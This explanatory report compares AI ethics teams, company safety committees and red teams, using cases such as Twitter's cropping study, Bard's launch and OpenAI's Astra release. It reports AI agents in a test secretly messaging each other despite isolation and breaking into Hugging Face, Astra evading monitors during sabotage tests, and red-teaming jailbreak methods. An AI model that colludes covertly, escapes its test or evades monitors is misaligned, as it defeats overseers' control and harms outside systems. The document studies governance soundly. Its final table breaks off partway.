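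According to Deng and colleagues' review, the lone volunteer is no longer typical, and a fairness test is more likely to be a routine step than a favour. One study in the review followed the same 26 practitioners from 2020 to 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most of the other evidence of progress compares different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may come from who took part.

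The review confirms what the older studies found about priorities. Practitioners still report that ethics work loses priority when it delays a launch or costs money, and some still fear that ethics reviews are turning into box-ticking. Companies seem to have made more progress in organising ethics work than in deciding what to do when its findings are unwelcome.

### Twitter's image cropping

Published decisions let readers compare an ethics team's advice with what the company did. In one of the clearest cases, Twitter stopped automatically cropping most photos, in line with its ethics team's research.

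Twitter introduced the cropping algorithm in 2018 to fit photos into people's feeds. The algorithm scored each part of a photo for how likely a person was to look there first, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring part. Before releasing it, Twitter tested it for bias by putting two faces from different groups into one image and recording which scored higher. It did this 200 times for each pair of groups. The tests showed no racial or gender bias, according to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). But in autumn 2020, users complained that the crop favoured white faces over Black ones.

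Two members of Twitter's META ethics team then studied the algorithm again with a researcher from another team. They joined random pairs of photos of people of different races and genders, and counted which person the algorithm chose. An unbiased algorithm would have chosen each side half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives these results:

| People compared | Group the algorithm favoured | Difference from equal treatment |
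|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

Users had also complained that the crop sometimes focused on women's bodies. The researchers found no sign of a general pattern. In each group, about three in every 100 crops centred on something other than the head, usually an object such as the number on a sports shirt.

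The differences were fairly small, and Twitter could have tried to remove them by adjusting the algorithm. The researchers argued that even a perfectly equal algorithm would take away people's choice about how to present themselves. Twitter concluded that cropping was "a decision best made by people", and began showing photos of standard shapes in full. The interview studies contain few results like this. Several groups in Rakova and colleagues' workshop had said that reviewers should first ask whether a product needs AI at all, and Twitter decided that cropping did not.

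It is less clear how much of this was due to the ethics team. On 1 October 2020, more than seven months before it published the study's results, Twitter said it was prioritizing work to reduce its reliance on automatic cropping. Users had complained before both the plan and the study. The new display was also popular in tests, so the company had a commercial reason to adopt it. The team's clearest contribution was finding a bias that Twitter's original tests had missed. It may also have strengthened the case for abandoning the algorithm instead of repairing it, but the published record can't show what Twitter would have done without the study.

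### Bing Image Creator

In 2022, members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team tested Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written requests. They found that typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo that Platformer obtained, they warned that the tool could hurt artists' livelihoods. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

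The team was worried about artists, but the memo's readers were responsible for a product, so the team based much of its case on Microsoft's interests. It warned of complaints from artists, bad publicity and damage to the brand, and said the risk was serious enough to need a remedy before that damage happened. This approach would have been familiar to the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed.

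The team suggested safeguards such as stopping users from entering the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI staff.

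Both statements may be true. Microsoft could have rejected the two safeguards and made smaller changes that the employees did not mention or thought inadequate. The company did not tell Platformer what it had changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes addressed the main problem. The case is reasonable evidence that the team saw an important harm early and that Microsoft turned down the remedies that would have restricted the product most, but it doesn't show that the memo had no effect.

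### Google's review of Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch of the chatbot Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported this in April, in an article that Communications Today also published as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. According to Business Insider (2023), the two employees recommended in their risk evaluation that Google block the release. Jen Gennai, the director of their team, Responsible Innovation, overruled the team's assessment.

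Other employees had found problems similar to those the reviewers raised. Google had asked staff to try Bard, and one reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death, according to Insurance Journal. In February, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reports that almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed.

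Google attached further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers as conditions to what it called a "limited experimental launch" of Bard. These conditions may have been a compromise with the reviewers, in which case their advice changed how Google released Bard without stopping the release. But according to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, one employee told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive new products' faults if the company called the products experiments. If so, the label was at least partly a commercial strategy, and Google might have used it whatever the reviewers wrote.

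It is also hard to say whether Google followed its ethics team's advice, because the team's reviewers and director disagreed. The reviewers recommended against release, but the director changed their assessment before it went to the executives. Google overrode the reviewers who had examined the product, while the director in charge of the team helped to approve the launch. If a company reported only the team's final position, its record would show no disagreement.

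Microsoft had a similar dispute about ten months before the one over Bard. Communications Today reports that ethicists and other employees wrote in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and undermine people's shared sense of what is true. Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. These warnings were much broader than the plane and scuba examples. An engineer can improve a dangerous answer about diving, but it is not obvious what change to one product, short of not releasing it, would protect critical thinking.

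### Why the total effect is unknown

Public cases are a poor sample of what ethics teams do. Twitter chose to publish a study that reflected fairly well on it, while the accounts of Bard and Bing Image Creator came from employees who had objected internally without success. Employees have little reason to leak a memo if their manager agreed with it. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethics review even where the formal structures remain. But he worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and chose companies partly because they had had public controversies, so he was likely to find conflict.

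Counting only visible changes will make ethics teams look less effective than they are, because their most useful advice may leave no record. If a reviewer persuades a product manager early in a project to leave out a risky feature, there may be no test result or memo to show it. Even when a team can point to a change, it can't easily show how much harm the change prevented. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had this problem when they tried to justify their budgets.

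Interviews can also mislead in the other direction. Interviewees are judging their own work, and have reasons to remember their successes and blame product managers for their failures. Those who agree to talk may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' legal advice. The researchers and the practitioners also belong to the same small field. For example, Rumman Chowdhury co-wrote Rakova and colleagues' study and helped review *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the paper behind Twitter's decision, before its release. This closeness gives researchers access and knowledge that outsiders lack, but also means that few of the people assessing ethics work are sceptical of its value.

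The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have compared similar companies with and without an ethics team to see whose products did more harm. A simple count of scandals would be misleading because large companies under public scrutiny are more likely both to set up a team and to have their failures reported, so a team created in response to trouble might look like its cause.

Companies could answer part of the question from their own records. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company that builds a fairness test into its software should track how often managers approve updates that fail it. The company could compare this rate before and after moving its ethics staff into product groups, or move them into some groups a year earlier than others and compare the results. This would cover only harms the company already knew how to measure, and the rate could fall just because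 someone had loosened the test. But it would show what managers did with the ethics staff's advice, which the staff often never learn.

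## Can a safety committee replace an ethics team?

A safety committee can take over an ethics team's job of advising on releases, and a few committees can also stop a release, which ethics teams seldom could. But committee members meet only occasionally and work from reports written by other staff, so they can do little about a problem nobody has brought to them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they decide on releases but much less about particular decisions, so outsiders can learn more about what powers the committees have than about how they use them.

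### From test results to a release at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI employees test each major new model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of senior staff that recommends safeguards. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or longer testing by human experts.

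OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

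When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each one, how well they work and what risk remains. The group judges whether the protections are enough and sends a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the final decision. These recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

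The group can therefore be only as good as the testing behind the two reports. OpenAI's Preparedness team supplied reports to the group, and the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded that team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, sits above the company's leaders. OpenAI told governments before the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until its concerns are resolved. So executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the committee can then stop them.

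The committee's formal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to a stated mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on the conditions that the committee would belong to the nonprofit that controls the company and could require safeguards, including a halt to a release. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. Few people who review AI products have had the support of such a rule, and the product managers who turned down ethics teams' advice were responsible for revenue.

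The states also tried to keep the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, partly independent of the business. Fortune (2025) reported that he sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although he can attend all the company board's meetings and see the safety information it receives. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI one year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, who are not on the company's board.

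### Anthropic leaves the decision to two people

Anthropic's main procedure has no equivalent of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release.

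They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The board and the trust therefore usually learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the trust must approve the report beforehand only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument convenient. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so may be the one who judges whether a decision depends heavily on the argument.

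Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It can release other models between reports.

Anthropic changed the basis for these decisions in February 2026. The original policy set levels of capability and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

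Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. But the change gives the two executives more discretion. An adviser who could once point to a missing protection and say that the company had promised to stop will now usually have to persuade them that the risks outweigh the benefits.

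Anthropic has added some checks on that discretion. Since April 2026, the trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

### Google and Microsoft

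Besides the Launch Review forum, Google DeepMind has had a further check for severe risks. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model's test results suggested that it was close to a dangerous capability, the company had to prepare a response plan, and a body such as its AGI Safety Council had to approve it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

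Microsoft's programme for sensitive uses is closer to a specialist team than to a committee. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to approve OpenAI's most advanced models before release.

The best-known case of a company bypassing a release committee involved that board. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had done so without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test used OpenAI's technology. It later confirmed that some results came from an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, and that the board had not reviewed the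 test beforehand.

Kokotajlo was partly repeating what colleagues had told him, so his account of how the board reacted is weaker evidence than the missing approval, which Microsoft confirmed. The engineers who ran the small test may not have considered it a release. But a rule that a committee must approve every release is of little use if a product team can decide for itself what counts as a release.

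### Releases that committees delayed

The most direct evidence that a committee has used its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for answers had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript and counts it as a sign that the committee works.

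Kolter gave this evidence in court, which makes it more reliable than a company's publicity, though he was describing his own committee while OpenAI was defending itself. His testimony would be more informative if the public knew which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether anything about them changed. The total number of releases it had reviewed is also unclear, and two delays in five releases would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in fifty. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because a request for data can lead staff to run a test they had skipped.

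A much larger case followed in August, when OpenAI had to apply its procedures to Astra, a model that it said might be its first Critical one in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was already handling an incident in which other models had broken out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
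|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
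| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 28 September | Was still writing a framework for the safety documents it wants before training runs |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. As far as outsiders can tell, these changes are bigger than those the ethics teams at Microsoft and Google obtained for Bing Image Creator and Bard.

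It is harder to say whether a committee was responsible. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee in its announcements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September. The two-week pause was also a response to the Hugging Face incident, which would have alarmed the company's leaders with or without a committee.

OpenAI and its critics also disagree about whether it kept to its own rules. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Astra arrived. Not For Private Gain says the company was therefore improvising. OpenAI says the safeguards it built in August reduce the risk enough under the existing framework.

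The critics have the better argument about procedure, even if the safeguards are good. A committee can check a model against a standard written in advance and refuse to release it. In August, OpenAI had no such standard for Critical models, so it had to decide what was sufficient while it was preparing to release Astra. It also accepted known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, although monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI was relying on. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall than the previous model, so the decision may have been reasonable. But outsiders can't see whether anyone on either committee argued for waiting.

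### China's compulsory committees

In China, an organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must by law set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. This requirement comes from the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which ten government bodies issued on a trial basis in 2023 and which took effect that December. The Measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies.

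A committee needs at least seven members, including people with ethical or legal expertise and some from outside the organisation. Researchers apply before they start a project. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, and must follow up on projects that carry more risk. The organisation must also get a second review from outside experts for certain kinds of research, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. It must register its committee with the government and report on the committee's work every year. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked for comments on a separate set of rules for AI.

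The Chinese approach differs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's mainly in its timing. Researchers have to describe the ethical risks before the work begins, when the plan is easier to change, and the risks don't have to be catastrophic to count. But the organisation appoints the committee, and its members also depend on what researchers tell them in their applications. The rules establish what a committee may do, but judging whether committees use that power against projects their own employer wants would require records of applications and refusals.

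### Five choices in designing a committee

In their paper on AI ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it has. They don't recommend one design for every company. Their questions are useful here because a committee can be strong on one and weak on another, and the power to block addresses only some of them.

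A safety committee can advise directors, oversee releases, interpret the company's principles and hear from whistleblowers. The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic deal mainly with catastrophic risk, which leaves out most of what ethics teams worked on. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said other policies would cover it. The chatbot that remembers its users' moods would therefore be unlikely to reach the Safety Advisory Group. The board committee's remit may be wider, since it covers "safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly defined those words.

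OpenAI's board committee has an unusual legal structure. It belongs to the nonprofit and is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety, which makes it harder to ignore or disband than a group of employees. However, OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain could not establish exactly which actions need approval.

The Safety Advisory Group's position is weaker. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But according to Not For Private Gain, the Governance Framework does not include the Preparedness Framework's rule that the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards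 are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for violating the Governance Framework, but bypassing the group might violate only the company's own policy.

Membership is a problem even for a committee with strong legal powers. Kolter is the only member of OpenAI's nonprofit board who does not also sit on the company's board. The two directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. The states required a second independent director by late October, but OpenAI had not named one by September. Directors on both boards must consider only the mission when they decide about safety, then return to considering the company's finances at the same meeting or the next one. Outsiders can also bring difficulties. Google announced an external AI ethics council in 2019 and cancelled it little more than a week later, after employees objected to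 some of the members.

The fourth question, how a committee decides, matters most when its members disagree. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Staff who ran the tests then have a chance to notice if a warning was left out. Anthropic's practice of giving the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees probably works better, because they don't have to suspect a problem and ask for the report.

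Resources are the weakest part of OpenAI's board committee. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help them oversee the company. The company must give the nonprofit the people and money it reasonably needs, but the agreement requiring this is not public. Without its own staff, the committee can ask for another test but has to rely on the company to run it. The chair's technical knowledge helps him question a report, but he would still have trouble discovering what it left out.

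### When nobody sends the problem to the committee

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can go wrong before a release committee has anything to decide. During the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but by 12 May they had begun to exchange messages on a board they had improvised. A team noticed this in May without understanding what it meant. Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and its staff's public talk about the incident, gives the later steps:

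- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July.
- Agents then broke into Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its own models were responsible.

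The people who chose to continue were running a test or repairing a server, not making a release decision, and each choice may have looked too small to bring to a committee. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the board committee about the earlier problems. After the incident, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

OpenAI's main monitors were also not running during the test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a problem for any committee that relies on capability thresholds, because it uses test results to decide what precautions a model needs, and here the testing itself was dangerous.

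A dedicated team might not have prevented this. OpenAI employed people who worked on safety full time, and some of its staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack. Yet nobody with the authority to stop the test seems to have put the May messages, the June warning and the July crash together. An ethics or safety team is better placed than a committee to make these connections, because its members work on such problems every day. But the interviews with ethics staff suggest that the team might well have had to ask somebody else to stop the work.

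Committees can also receive a weaker account of a problem than staff originally gave. Google's reviewers recommended against releasing Bard, but their director changed the assessment before it reached the senior leaders who approved the launch. More power to block the launch would not have helped those leaders if they had not seen the original recommendation.

OpenAI's response to the incident relies less on committees than one might expect. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that examine models' internal activity during training and tests, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they monitor. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes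 that the alert is a false alarm. This gives the people on hand some power to block work when something goes wrong, at least for problems the monitors can recognise.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any advanced training run of the kind OpenAI had paused in August. A committee that read those documents could act months before a release, though the developer's own staff would still have written them.

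## Can a red team replace an ethics team?

A red team can do part of an ethics team's work, mainly finding failures in a system that already runs. Its members test the system themselves, so they rely less on other people's summaries than a safety committee does. But they usually leave fixes to others, and they start too late to ask whether the company should build the product.

### How Microsoft organises its tests

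*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the AI Red Team that Microsoft set up in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It began by testing for security flaws, such as ways to steal data, and has increasingly tested for harmful content as well, such as hate speech or material about self-harm.

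A red team first decides what to look for by starting with the damage a system could do in the real world and working backwards to how that might happen. The possible damage depends on where people will use the system, because a model that summarises patients' medical records can do much more harm than the same model helping someone write a story. The team also decides whether to imitate an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident, although most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

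Testers use software to send and score far more requests than they could by hand. Its scores are unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so the red team asks experts to judge those answers. In some operations, testers talked to a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable answer from a risky one.

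The red team records the steps that led to each failure, the weakness behind it and its likely effect. The product team then has to fix the weakness, since Microsoft's red team is responsible only for identifying risks. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and fixing. A fix can create a new problem, so a good retest covers more than the original failure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their tests in much more detail than the results. They mention a change to the product in only one of their five case studies. In that case, testers found an outdated component in a video-processing application that could have exposed internal systems, and the developers updated and isolated the component. In another, testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's gender. They generated 50 images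 for each request and recorded the gender of the people shown. The case study does not include the totals or mention any change that followed.

### A month of testing before a launch

Developers also describe red teaming in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of models the company released in July 2026. Four private red-teaming firms got access on 3 June, a little over a month before the card came out. The pre-launch part of GPT-4o's red teaming in 2024 lasted about two and a half months, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Testers may not have worked throughout these periods of access.

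OpenAI asked the firms to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different forbidden requests. The tests covered biological risks and cyberattacks. To count, a jailbreak had to produce forbidden answers in several test cases, and testers marked the answers against written criteria. OpenAI then tried the jailbreaks on longer tasks to see whether someone could use them for sustained hacking. The firms could also see how OpenAI's monitoring software classified each request, which a real attacker could not.

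OpenAI says it dealt with all the firms' findings before launch. It reports that one jailbreak, found by its own automated testing, succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the models separately and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. A company can therefore truthfully say it fixed everything a group of testers found, even though the system still has other failures of the same kind.

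OpenAI had a more detailed way of rating the severity of jailbreaks by September, when it released Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff first check how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much it reduces the model's skill, since a jailbreak that leaves the model incompetent is less dangerous. Testers send in a full record of each attack so that staff can reproduce it. OpenAI also tried jailbreaks from earlier models on Astra and found no significant loss of protection.

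### Vague goals and unpublished results

OpenAI's cards are more specific than the earlier public accounts compared in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisers ran a single round of tests, while others used the first results to choose what to test next. One exercise dealt specifically with national security, but most had broad goals such as finding "harmful" behaviour.

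Organisers hoped a broad goal would lead testers to try many different things, but testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce. Harder areas may have gone untested. Specialists had more time and explored their subjects in more depth than paid crowdworkers and conference visitors, who worked within time limits.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One organiser released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks, while others considered their findings too sensitive to publish. Secrecy is reasonable if a finding would help someone build a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company fixed the problem. Even OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 omits the number of failures the four private firms found.

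Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Their sample came from news stories and public reports, so they accept that companies may do better work in private. They also list questions for organisers, including who must fix the problems and how the company will hold that person to account.

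In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), four members of Microsoft Research argue that red teaming is a social problem as well as a technical one, because people have to decide what counts as harm. They compare it with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content and often underestimated what women and minority groups faced. A red team might likewise find thousands of failures without considering that a user's violent partner could read what a chatbot remembers.

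Gillespie and colleagues also say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find are ever fixed. Their essay is based on earlier research into similar work, so it gives good reasons to look for these weaknesses in red teams but doesn't measure them.

### Managers who want the test to go well

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, a study of red teaming in China, interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began after the developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage may mean redesigning the product and missing the launch date.

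One tester worked on weather prediction software. His team paused the sensors connected to the AI system, and the engineers defending it could not fix the flaw. Managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. Another tester said his boss had hinted on the fifth day that they should let the defenders win, because it would save trouble later. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

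Some organisations tested mainly for what the authorities might punish. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote requests to see whether the chatbot would use them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, which would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

Ren and colleagues' interviewees were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers. Their accounts can't show how common this pressure is, even in China. But they resemble what Ahlawat and colleagues heard from American ethics staff, who could also measure a problem but not make anyone fix it.

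### Are red-team findings harder to dismiss?

Red teams may have an advantage over ethics teams because they can show product staff a failure. When an ethicist warns that a chatbot could weaken people's critical thinking, a product manager can reply that it probably won't. But if a tester has recorded the chatbot encouraging self-harm, the manager can repeat the conversation and read the answer. Engineers can also check a fix by running the same test again.

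Red teaming works better for some failures than for others. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that ordinary security flaws are usually easy to reproduce, explain and rate. Harmful content is harder, because a model may give a dangerous answer once and a safe one the next time. Testers often can't tell why it gave the dangerous answer or what other requests would have the same effect, and people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Red teaming therefore has the smallest advantage for many of the problems that ethics teams work on.

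Managers can also dismiss a failure they have seen. The weather system's managers knew the testers had paused its sensors, and Google launched Bard after employees reported that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane.

OpenAI's record looks better, but staff may have fixed the jailbreaks because the company's rules barred them from launching without adequate safeguards. No study seems to have compared how often product teams act on red-team findings with how often they act on ethics staff's warnings.

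### Which of the five jobs a red team can do

A red team is well suited to finding harms that nobody asked about, as long as they appear when someone uses the system. Microsoft's testers look for kinds of harm that standard tests don't yet cover. For example, they investigated whether a persuasive model could run telephone scams by itself.

Red teams are less likely to notice harms that build up slowly. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test requests for red teaming. Nineteen worked only with single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Most interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company testers may do better. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues first approached the creators of the most widely used collections,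 so the result is more relevant to tests that other people run.

Testing several messages in a row helps, but it does not reproduce months of use. A tester could check whether the chatbot that remembers users' moods discourages someone from seeing friends. OpenAI has a test of this sort, which measures how Astra handles emotional reliance in users under 18. But finding out whether lonely people actually see less of their friends after six months requires following real users for that long, which a red team that finishes before launch can't do.

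A red team also can't easily ask whether the product should exist, because its task begins with a product and a list of possible failures. For example, it could have found the bias in Twitter's cropping algorithm and then approved a version that treated every group equally, without asking whether Twitter should crop photos automatically.

Red teams do only part of the work of setting standards. Their findings can lead to new standard tests, but the teams need a policy that defines what counts as a failure. At Microsoft, the red team works with the Office of Responsible AI to define the categories of harmful content. If a company closed the office that wrote its policy, the red team would have to write a new policy itself or keep testing against the old one.

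Red teams usually leave it to others to help product staff fix the weaknesses they find. At some of the Chinese organisations, the same people found weaknesses and suggested how to fix them. This saves time, but one interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults in predictable places.

A red team can give good advice on a release because it has seen what the system does. It can also carry some knowledge from one product to the next. For example, OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models, and its outside testers have worked on several launches. But people can't learn from old tests why the company made its past decisions.

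### Three reviews compared with one that managers act on

Companies often respond to these gaps by adding reviews. A product might go through product review, red teaming and a safety committee, so that each can catch what the others miss. An example with invented numbers shows when this works.

Suppose each of the three reviews catches 60 per cent of a product's problems. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, of the problems. If they all miss the same problems, 40 per cent will go undetected, the same as with a single review.

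A company still has to act on what reviewers find. Suppose that 70 per cent of the findings reach senior managers, who act on half of those. Compare this with a single review that also catches 60 per cent of problems and reports 70 per cent of its findings, but whose reports managers act on 90 per cent of the time. For every 1,000 problems, the invented numbers give these results:

| Arrangement | Found | Reported to managers | Fixed |
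|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviews, independent misses | 936 | 655 | 328 |
| Three reviews, same blind spots | 600 | 420 | 210 |
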